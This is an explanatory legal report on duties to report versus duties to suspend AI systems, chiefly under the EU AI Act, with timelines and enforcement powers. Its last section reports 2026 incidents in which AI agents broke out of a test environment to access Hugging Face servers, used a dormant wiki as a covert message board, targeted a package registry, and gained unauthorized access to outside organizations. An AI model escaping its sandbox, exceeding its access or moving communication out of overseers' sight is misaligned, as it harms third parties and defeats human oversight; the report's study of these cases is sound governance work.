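# Legal duties to suspend AI systems compared with duties to report incidents

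## How does a duty to report differ from a duty to suspend?

Product safety law imposes two main duties on a company when something it sells or uses turns out to be dangerous. A duty to report requires the company to notify an authority of an incident or hazard, usually within a set time. A duty to suspend requires it to stop supplying or using the product once a stated condition holds, without waiting for an order. Laws on medical devices, vehicles and consumer goods contain versions of both, and lawmakers have begun to include them in laws on artificial intelligence (AI), most fully in the European Union's AI Act of 2024.

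Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to rank emergency patients by urgency, and a nurse notices that it keeps placing stroke patients too low. Under a duty only to report, the hospital must tell the authority about the problem but can keep using the system, whereas a duty to suspend requires it to turn the system off and have staff rank patients themselves. The report may lead to a suspension later, and it may also protect patients in other hospitals, which one hospital's suspension does not.

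### Four legal designs

The lightest design requires the company to report incidents. Article 73 of the EU AI Act places this duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies or other parties that develop or market systems for sensitive uses such as hiring or medical care. They must report any serious incident, meaning one that leads to a listed harm such as death or serious injury, to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. The duty applies after the harm has happened, if the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and the provider initially judges whether this is so. What happens next depends on who receives the report. The AI Act gives the authority a matter of days to take measures. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most capable AI models, also require incident reports, but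 as the legal scholar Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026), neither specifies what the receiving office must do with them.

A stronger design obliges the company to stop on its own initiative. The EU AI Act's *Article 26* puts this duty on the deployer, the organization that uses the system professionally (here, the hospital). A deployer with "reason to consider" that the system may present a risk, even when staff follow the instructions, must inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and must suspend its use. It must do so even if nobody has been harmed. *Article 20* sets a looser duty for the provider. A provider with reason to consider that its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate", so a provider that can repair the system may be able to keep it running. Neither duty applies yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI*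 (2026), an amending regulation, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, and both duties now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

Other laws let an authority decide whether to order a stop. These powers vary considerably in strength, and Perez compares two American examples. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant, because the Secretary of Labor must ask a court for the order. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator may issue its own order, for up to sixty days, where a lawsuit is impracticable. In practice, a discretionary power leads to a stop only if the facts meet the legal threshold and officials choose to act. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the European regulator on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration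 on 13 March, all before any finding of cause.

Finally, a law can require the authority to order a stop. The Seveso Directive, the EU law on major industrial accidents, requires member states to prohibit the operation of a plant whose safety measures are seriously deficient. Article 79 of the EU AI Act is similar. A market surveillance authority that evaluates a potentially risky system and finds that it breaches the Act must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the operator does not take adequate action in time, the authority must itself prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the system. The authority still has some discretion, because its obligation begins only when it finds a breach, so a slow evaluation delays the obligation, and the authority can at first meet it by demanding a correction while the system stays in use.

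Most laws that provide for suspension combine several of these designs. The EU AI Act has all four, since the European Commission also holds a discretionary power over general-purpose models. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authority. The authority can also require a suspension "when necessary", whether or not the company has failed to act. Under US medical device law, according to AHRMM (2021), an American association of hospital supply managers, manufacturers usually recall devices voluntarily and must report corrections and removals made to reduce a health risk, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) orders recalls in rare cases.

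Few laws written specifically for AI impose either duty. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments, including technical standards and company policies, and found that only seven contained any binding requirement to stop. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), reporting duties on providers are "almost entirely an EU phenomenon". South Korea's general AI statute creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The country's reporting duty is in guidelines for the financial sector and binds financial companies.

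### The five steps of intervention time

Intervention time runs from the first sign of a hazard to the moment people are no longer exposed to it. It has five parts. Someone notices the hazard (detection), and the news reaches a person or body that can act on it (reporting). That person or body works out whether the hazard is real and serious enough to need a response (assessment), then chooses one (decision). The final part is carrying out that response until the exposure ends (execution). The table shows who carries out each step under each design.

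| Step | Company must report | Company must stop by itself | Authority may order a stop | Authority must order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Company | Company | Company, authority or an outsider | Company, authority or an outsider |
| Reporting | Company to authority | Not needed before the stop | Needed unless the authority finds the hazard itself | Needed unless the authority finds the hazard itself |
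| Assessment | Authority | Company | Authority | Authority |
| Decision | Left open | Company, with no choice once the trigger is met | Authority, free to decline | Authority, with no choice after its finding |
| Execution | Left open | Company | Company | Company, or the authority if the company fails |

Every design still requires detecting the problem and carrying out the suspension. If a company must suspend its system without waiting for an order, there is no delay while a report reaches officials and they assess it and decide. If an authority must order the suspension, all of these steps remain, but officials who know enough to act can no longer choose to do nothing.

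Reports can also be slow to reach the right authority. The AI Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that this division could hinder timely intervention when the system is an AI agent, one that pursues goals with little human oversight. Most frameworks don't require good enough records to measure these delays. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the European Commission distinguishes the dates when an incident started, was detected and ended. Those dates show how long detection took, but not whether the remaining time was spent on a regulator's assessment or a company's repair.

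Each step in the chain adds delay and lowers the chance that the system is stopped. For example, a stop might require four steps: the company notices the hazard, the company reports it, the authority assesses it and decides to act, and the company carries out the order. If each step had an illustrative 80% chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the whole chain would succeed about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41). A company that must stop by itself doesn't need to report first, so three steps remain and the success rate rises to about 51%.

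That improvement depends on companies deciding against their own systems as readily as an authority would. If the company's decision step succeeds less than 64% of the time, the short chain does worse than the long one. There are reasons to expect a lower figure. The company has to detect the hazard and then admit to it against its own interest. Under the AI Act, the deployer monitors the system using instructions that the provider wrote, and Perez objects that the Act gives the deployer no independent means of finding the risks those instructions miss. Our hospital cannot inspect the model, but if someone is looking, it can notice misplaced stroke patients and switch off its own copy. Every other hospital keeps using the system until the provider or an authority acts, so the deployer has to report the problem as well as suspend its own use.

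Perez had two language models from rival companies independently classify some 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported AI harms, and resolved their disagreements under rules fixed beforehand. In 972 of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, or about 80%, no one stopped the system. In 340 of those cases, someone could have stopped it but did not. In the other 632, stopping the system was conceivable, but either the technology or the legal authority to do so was missing. Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions, such as Microsoft's removal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, 58 were agency orders, and 41 were court orders. The rest were platform or cloud cut-offs and technical cut-offs inside the system.

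Companies sometimes stop their own systems, somewhat more often than agencies force them to. These figures cannot show what a legal duty would add, because they mix voluntary stops with any that the law required. They probably also overstate the failure rate for present purposes. The database misses stops that quietly prevented harm, and Perez's coding rules exclude withdrawals that follow a completed harm. For example, when a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall in 2016, the mall docked its robots within days, but the case still counts as "no stop". Docking the robots ended the exposure of other children, which is what intervention time measures.

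### Withdrawal, recall, restriction and disabling

Legal systems use different terms for stopping an AI system, so a careless comparison can mislead. Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, withdrawal means preventing a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting a system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A withdrawal alone therefore doesn't stop a hospital from using a system it already runs. Disabling makes a system unusable where it is, which for software may only require cutting off access.

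A restriction leaves the system available but narrows who may use it, or for what. In practice, it can lead to a full withdrawal. In June 2026, a US order barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew both models from all users because it could not sort them by nationality. A suspension halts use or supply but can end, and Perez finds no AI instrument that settles who may authorize a return to service.

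American usage is looser. For products regulated by the FDA, US federal regulations define a recall as a firm's "removal or correction" of a marketed product. Under FDA guidance, a correction can be a repair, an adjustment or a new label that leaves the product where it is. The FDA uses the milder term "market withdrawal" for cases involving a minor violation or none at all, such as routine stock rotation, whereas an EU withdrawal may concern a system that has seriously injured people.

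A US recall can halt the use of a product. Under the eCFR, a recall notice should generally convey that further distribution or use "should cease immediately". But the product often stays in service. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars over Autosteer, a driver-assistance feature, and every car stayed on the road. Tesla carried out the recall through an over-the-air software update that added driver-monitoring alerts and restrictions.

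### What "faster" and "more reliable" mean

One design is faster than another if it shortens total intervention time. An authority that orders a stop within an hour of receiving a report has not intervened quickly if the company took a month to notice the hazard, or if half the dangerous units are still in use a year later. An intervention counts only if it removes the hazard, whether it is called a repair or a recall.

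Reliability depends on both how often a design ends the danger when a system is dangerous and how often it leaves a safe system alone. A regulator could score perfectly on the first by shutting down every system. Two cases in Perez show that even an escalator's stop button involves this trade-off. In February 2026, a man caught in an escalator near Boston was fatally injured while riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button. Washington's transit authority had earlier chosen not to publicize its buttons because a prankster's sudden stop could make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider.

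Wrongly stopping a larger system does more harm. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order, faulting the government for assuming that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. Rigs still left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. In the hospital, the harm from a wrongful stop depends on how well tired staff rank patients without the system. A lower threshold for suspension, such as "reason to consider" instead of a proven causal link, will stop more dangerous systems but also more safe ones. Incident databases help measure only the first effect, because they record harms and near misses and will seldom include a safe system that someone switched off unnecessarily.

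## What must happen under the EU AI Act when a high-risk system proves dangerous?

The EU AI Act divides the response to a dangerous system among the deployer, the provider and the national market surveillance authority. The deployer usually has to act first, because its staff see the system in use.

### The deployer's stop and the provider's correction

Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act requires our hospital to suspend its triage system once it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk. The Act uses the definition of risk in Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance, under which a product presents a risk if it could harm health, safety or another protected interest beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended use. All triage systems and nurses misrank some patients, and the Act sets no acceptable error rate, so the hospital has to judge whether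 its system errs too often or too badly.

The hospital needs nobody's permission to suspend the system. It must notify the provider and the authority "without undue delay", but the Act sets no separate deadline for the suspension. A hospital could hardly defend reporting a system as dangerous on Monday and using it until Friday, though a dispute over a few hours would be harder to settle. The duty to suspend covers only risks that arise when staff follow the instructions. If nurses caused the errors by typing symptoms into the wrong fields, Article 26(5) would not oblige the hospital to switch the system off.

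If a patient has already suffered serious harm, the hospital must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the provider's duty to report. Draft guidance from the European Commission treats a provider as unreachable after 24 hours of silence, according to the law firm Freshfields' commentary *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). If a public body, such as a public hospital, finds that a system it plans to use is missing from the EU's database of high-risk systems, it must not use that system, whether or not the system seems dangerous.

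Under Article 20 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must act when the system breaches the Act, whether or not anyone is in danger. A dangerous system will often be in breach. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, and a system that keeps ranking stroke patients too low probably isn't. But if a system meets every requirement and is still dangerous, Article 20 does not require the provider to repair or stop it.

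A provider that takes corrective action must tell its distributors and, where applicable, deployers, so other hospitals would learn of the fault. If the system also presents a risk, the provider must immediately investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the risk, and inform the authority. This notification can reach officials earlier than an incident report because it is required even if no one has been hurt.

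### Reporting a serious incident

Under Article 73, a provider must report incidents involving any of four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it has established a likely causal link between the system and the incident, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident.

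Some incidents have shorter reporting deadlines. The provider has ten days if someone has died, and two days if critical infrastructure is disrupted or there is a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests across several member states. A provider that doesn't yet know enough may send an incomplete report and finish it later.

These periods start when the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so slow detection delays every later step. The EU AI Act does not specify when the deployer's awareness counts. On a strict reading, a provider could lose several of its 15 days because the hospital using its system was slow to notify it.

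The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) reads the causation requirement broadly. A system counts as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without its failure, even if a person made the final decision. In one example, similar to our hospital case, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. The draft excludes incidents that result from unexpected errors by users.

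The draft's thresholds for harm are much narrower. An infringement of fundamental rights is reportable only if it significantly interferes with those rights "on a large scale". A recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender qualifies, but a single unfair rejection probably doesn't, and the draft doesn't quantify "large scale". For critical infrastructure, the examples of irreversible disruption include the loss of a power substation that would take years to replace. A two-day blackout would therefore not be reportable in itself, although a death during the blackout could be. The European Commission wants to limit reporting because authorities would otherwise receive reports that call for no action. These limits also exclude near misses and reversible failures, which could have given an earlier warning.

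This guidance still appears to be a draft. The Act required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish the draft for consultation until 26 September 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission still listed the guidance as under preparation. Even final guidance would not bind the courts.

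A provider that reports an incident must then investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. To preserve evidence, however, before notifying the authority the provider may not carry out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance counts software updates, configuration changes and modified log files as such alterations. A provider that wants to patch its triage software on the first day should therefore notify the authority first. It can send an incomplete report within hours and does not have to wait for approval, so the rule need not delay a repair by much. Cutting off access while leaving the software and its logs intact should raise even less difficulty.

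The Act sets clearer fines for failing to act than for failing to report. A deployer that breaches Article 26, or a provider that breaches its duty to take corrective action, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for smaller companies). The Act does not list Article 73 among the provisions that carry this fine, so the penalty for a late report to a national authority depends largely on national law.

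For medical devices, Article 73 requires providers to report only infringements of fundamental rights. If a hospital's triage software is legally a medical device, its provider reports a patient's death under device law, which has its own deadlines. A similar limit applies to providers of certain other high-risk systems who already have equivalent reporting duties under sectoral laws.

### What the authority must do

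The authority must take "appropriate measures, as provided for in Article 19" of Regulation 2019/1020 within seven days of receiving a report. Article 19 applies only to products that present a serious risk, meaning one that calls for rapid intervention. Authorities must ensure that such a product is withdrawn or recalled if nothing else would eliminate the risk, or that its supply is prohibited. They must use a risk assessment to decide whether the risk is serious.

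The seven-day duty therefore doesn't require an authority to order a stop if it finds the risk less than serious. The AI Act doesn't specify what other measures would be appropriate, or what should happen if seven days are too few to assess a complicated system. The authority must notify the Commission of the incident immediately, whether or not it has acted.

Article 79 of the EU AI Act sets out a longer procedure, which can begin without an incident report. The authority must evaluate an AI system if it has "sufficient reason" to consider that the system presents a risk. If it finds a breach, it must order the operator to take corrective action. The operator then has at most 15 working days to comply, or less if the relevant product law sets a shorter period. "Operator" includes deployers as well as providers, so the authority could address its order to the hospital.

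If the operator fails to act, the authority must provisionally ban, restrict or recall the system, but only in its own national market. Other member states and the Commission have three months to object. The operator must correct every affected system it has made available anywhere in the EU.

Authorities get most of their practical powers from Regulation 2019/1020, which the AI Act extends to AI systems. Article 14 of that regulation allows them to demand documents and inspect premises without warning. Article 16 allows them to require a company to withdraw or recall a product, warn its users or make it inoperable. As a last resort, authorities can require internet companies to restrict access to a website that offers the system, if a serious risk persists and the company ignores an order. Under Article 18, a company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before an authority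 issues an order. In urgent cases, the authority can issue the order first and hear the company afterwards.

The authority has the most discretion early in the Article 79 procedure. It decides when its reasons for concern are sufficient, and the Act sets no deadline for the evaluation. The later steps are mandatory, though the authority still chooses how severe they are. An understaffed authority could take a year to evaluate a dangerous system, leaving it in use throughout, without missing any deadline in Article 79.

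### Compliant but dangerous systems, and missing paperwork

Article 82 covers high-risk systems that pass the evaluation but still present a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The authority must consult the national body responsible for protecting fundamental rights and then require the operator to remove the risk. This closes much of the gap in Article 20, but it depends on an order issued only after a full evaluation. The authority may set a deadline, but the 15-working-day cap does not apply. Article 82 also has no equivalent of the provisional measures in Article 79, so an authority facing an operator that refuses to comply would have to rely on Regulation 2019/1020. The Commission decides whether the national measure was justified.

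Article 83 covers formal breaches, which authorities can act on without proving that a system is dangerous. These include a missing CE marking (the symbol declaring that a product meets EU rules), a missing registration in the EU database, and unavailable technical documentation. The authority must require the provider to end the breach. If the breach persists, the authority must take proportionate measures to restrict or prohibit the system, or have it withdrawn or recalled. The article does not apply to a dangerous system whose paperwork is complete. An official can check a database entry in minutes, whereas showing that a hiring system discriminates may take months of statistical work, so authorities may find formal breaches easier to pursue against a careless provider.

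### A worked example: a biased hiring system in January 2028

Suppose a provider starts selling a new system for screening job applications in mid-December 2027. On Monday, 10 January 2028 (day 0), an employer using the system discovers that it has been rejecting qualified women on a large scale, and tells the provider the same day. The provider reports this to the authority as late as the law permits. The authority then takes four weeks to evaluate the system and hear the provider, and orders a correction on the day it finishes. The four weeks are an assumption, since the Act sets no limit for the evaluation. The working-day count ignores national holidays.

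| Step | Who | Latest lawful day | Does use have to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend use; inform provider and authority | Employer | No fixed day | Yes, at this employer |
| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall | Provider | "Immediately", no fixed day | Not if a correction is enough |
| Report a widespread infringement | Provider | Day 2 (12 January) | No |
| Report any other rights infringement | Provider | Day 15 (25 January) | No |
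| Take measures after a day-15 report | Authority | Day 22 (1 February) | Only if the risk is serious |
| Finish the evaluation and order corrective action | Authority | No fixed day; here day 50 (29 February) | Not if the order allows a correction |
| Comply with the order | Provider | Day 71 (21 March) | Not if a correction is enough |
| Impose provisional measures | Authority | No fixed day; here from day 72 (22 March) | Yes, if the measure is a ban or recall |

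Use of the system could stop on day 0, because the employer can switch off its own copy and the provider can disable the system for every customer. An authority that learned of the problem that day could also act immediately under Regulation 2019/1020 if it judged the risk serious and urgent.

None of the dates in the table is a final deadline for stopping use. Under these assumptions, if both companies ignore their duties and the authority doesn't consider the risk serious, the earliest compulsory stop is on day 72. Those 72 days include 15 for the provider to report and 21 to comply with the order. Each extra week of evaluation delays the stop by a week. If the same bias affected applicants in enough member states to count as a widespread infringement, the provider would have to report by day 2, which would bring the stop forward by 13 days.

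The example also assumes unusually quick detection. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, and an employer may need months of data to notice a pattern. If detection took six months, the deadlines would be the same, but they would not have protected the women rejected in the meantime.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The European Union's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act. Section 1 defines which systems are high-risk, Section 2 sets their technical requirements, and Section 3 sets out the duties of providers and deployers, including those in Articles 20 and 26. For the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, these sections now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August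 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 73, 79, 82 and 83, which are in a different chapter from the sections it postponed. The consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* confirms that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. But Article 73 binds providers of high-risk systems, and legally there are none yet. The Commission told member states in December 2025 that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so duties elsewhere in the Act that depend on that status have no practical effect before then. Its presentation, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII* (2025), was about the proposal, but the final law postpones the same sections. By the same reasoning, Articles 82 and 83 have no practical effect yet either.

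Article 79 of the EU AI Act can already be used because it covers any AI system that presents a risk, but the authority must find a breach of a rule currently in force. Breaches of two such sets of rules, the bans in Article 5 and the transparency duties in Article 50, are among the possible grounds for provisional measures. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned "nudification" apps, which produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. An authority that finds such an app in breach must order corrective action. A biased hiring system probably breaches no AI Act rule yet in force, so until December 2027 authorities would have to use other laws against it, such as equality and data protection law.

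Many high-risk systems will remain exempt even after the new dates, because those already on the market by then come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the date can keep selling that model unchanged under the exemption. If our hiring company had made its first sale in November 2027 instead of December, the employer would have had no duty under Article 26 to suspend the system. The exemption does not apply to prohibited practices, and it ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A public hospital with an older triage system may therefore have no duty to suspend it until almost four years from now.

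Duties may also differ for medical devices and some other regulated products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection and can therefore replace parts of the AI Act. The provisions it may limit include Article 20 but not Article 26. Device law could therefore replace the provider's duty to correct a device, while the hospital's duty to suspend its use would remain.

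The Omnibus also moved supervision of some systems from national authorities to the AI Office. The AI Office alone supervises the provider if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, with exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure and a few other areas. The provider then reports serious incidents to the AI Office, which takes on the seven-day duty. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to step in, but the AI Office may take up to four months only to say whether it intends to use its powers, which is longer than the whole 72-day sequence in the example. National authorities keep their powers over independent deployers, so they could still order an employer to stop using such a system while they wait for the AI Office's reply.

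### Few working authorities and no known orders

These procedures need authorities that can carry them out. Member states had to designate theirs by 2 August 2025, and many were late. The Digital Omnibus gives the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities" as one reason for the postponement. There seems to be no reliable count of how many now operate. Callahan (2026), in *EU’s AI Act ‘Teeth Pulled’ by Digital Omnibus*, gives a figure of nine out of 27 member states for June 2026, but this is a single news article. A formally established authority may also lack the staff or legal powers to act.

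In the presentation to the Council of the European Union, the Commission estimated that the AI Office would need 53 additional full-time posts for its new supervisory role, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing staff. It estimated that leaving supervision of the same systems to the member states would have required 117 posts across the EU. Neither figure includes the much larger group of systems that national authorities continue to supervise.

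No authority is publicly known to have ordered a company to correct, withdraw or recall an AI system under Article 79. The article has applied for only four months, and the duties most likely to lead to such orders do not apply yet. There is therefore no record of how long an evaluation takes, which is the largest unknown in estimating how quickly authorities can intervene under the Act.

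## What can the European Commission do about a dangerous general-purpose model?

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under a separate part of the AI Act, which the Commission enforces itself through the AI Office. It has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, whereas the main duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. These powers could matter to our hospital if the fault in its triage software came from an underlying general-purpose model, because other products using that model might share the fault until the developer corrected or withdrew the model.

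For these models, the Act requires developers to report incidents, and the Commission may order suspension. It has no equivalent of Article 26, which requires a deployer to stop using a system, or Article 79, which requires an authority to act once it finds a breach. The closest thing to a duty to suspend is in the Code of Practice, which developers can choose to follow to show that they comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to proceed with a model only while they judge its systemic risks (large-scale harms, such as major cyberattacks) acceptable by criteria they set themselves. Otherwise, they must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

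### Reporting "without undue delay"

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones. They must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. The Act sets no number of days, but the Code does. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary, sets out, the deadline depends on the harm:

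- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model)
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations

These periods run from the moment the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so slow detection delays the report here too. The first report must cover the harm, the chain of events, the available evidence and the company's response, but the company may leave gaps if it records them. It then sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution. The company carries out the investigation itself, and *Improving Frontier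 AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, criticizes the EU regime for not requiring an independent external one.

The Code also covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, compliance consultant Hennis (2026) points out that signatories must consider near misses when they identify systemic risks, and must reassess their safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. But a near miss alone does not require a report to the AI Office.

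A general-purpose model provider that fails to report risks a clearer penalty than under Article 73, where the fine depends largely on national law. The Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach of the Act (European Commission, *Article 101*). Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have a transitional period, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026), so the reporting duty may not yet cover some of them.

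### From a request for information to a recall

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers that lawmakers designed to escalate. The Commission first asks for information, then evaluates the model, and then requests measures.

The European Commission can request information from a model's provider under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. The request must state its purpose, legal basis and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

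*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure, lets evaluators ask for the source code, the model's weights and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also require the company to turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its turnover, but the fine doesn't remove the model from the market. If the provider still refuses, Article 93 doesn't provide for a further step, such as the ban or recall that a national authority must impose under Article 79.

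| Power | What must come first | Time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Nothing | The Commission sets a deadline for the answer |
| Evaluate the model | Insufficient information or a systemic risk to investigate | The Commission sets a deadline for access, but has none for finishing |
| Request mitigation | An evaluation that raises "serious and substantiated concern" | None in Article 93 |
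| Request a restriction, withdrawal or recall | A judgment that it is "necessary and appropriate" | None in Article 93 |
| Order urgent interim measures | A risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement | None |
| Impose a fine | Preliminary findings and a chance to respond | At least 21 days for the company's reply |

Read literally, Article 93 makes it easier for the Commission to request a recall than mitigation measures, because only mitigation measures require a prior evaluation. In practice, the Commission would struggle to show that a recall was necessary if it had not considered anything milder. Article 93 also lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the appointment of EU representatives, but not with Article 55, which includes the duty to report serious incidents. If a company doesn't report an incident, the Commission can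 demand the information under Article 91 or fine the company, but it cannot use this part of Article 93 to make the company file the report.

Before requesting information or measures, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, though the Commission doesn't have to offer one. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. A willing company might agree to a restriction within days, which would avoid a legal dispute. But the Act sets no limit on how long the dialogue lasts, and the model can stay in use throughout, so an unwilling provider could use the dialogue to gain time.

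The Commission normally has to hear from the company before it requests a measure. A recital of the Act, as reproduced by Springlex (2024), extends the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020 to model providers. These rights include ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases.

The implementing regulation adds a quicker route. Before opening proceedings for a fine, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. It needs only a prima facie (first-sight) finding that the company has infringed the Act, but it can't use this route against a dangerous model that complies with the Act. A company might also challenge this power in court, because Article 101 authorizes the Commission to adopt only "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards"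 for fine proceedings, and a ban on supplying a model arguably goes beyond that.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and accessed the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing* reports that OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident". The breach was public by 22 July, when Forbes Romania covered it (Pană 2026, *Modele AI de la OpenAI au compromis, în timpul unei evaluări interne*). OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but the published accounts do not establish how long it took or whether it met the Code's five-day deadline for cyberattacks.

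The Commission could not compel anyone to act until its powers started on 2 August. The unit in charge of them had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. By the end of August, the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese news site, lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients. But Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that the requests went mainly to companies not already in informal contact with the AI Office, and that the Commission would not say whether either company had received one.

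On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed a second incident, in which its agents had used DseWiki, a dormant German-language wiki, as a message board. The activity dated from the spring, and Hennis cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks before saying anything publicly. According to Hennis and Cornelißen, the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki. The Commission refused to say when it had received the report, so outsiders cannot calculate how long OpenAI took to file it.

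Even the existence of that report is disputed. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, states that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki incident.

On 11 September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It said it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. A week later, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report. By then, at least 110 days had passed since the event, although it is unclear when OpenAI learned of it.

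On the day the researchers published their findings, a journalist asked the Commission about OpenAI's agents. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Regnier was describing a legal power and did not announce a plan to use it. The day before, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5, but nothing indicates that this was a formal evaluation under Article 92.

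In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed further requests for information on topics such as security and external evaluation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story, they concerned the Hugging Face breach and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

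According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

More than four months after the Hugging Face breach, the Commission's only known enforcement steps are requests for information. It has announced no formal evaluation, recall or fine. In an open letter, The Future Society, two other civil society groups and the researcher Stuart Russell urge EU leaders to support the full sequence of powers, up to removal from the market. They also call for more capacity to verify companies' claims, because the strictest obligations depend on what developers declare about their own models.

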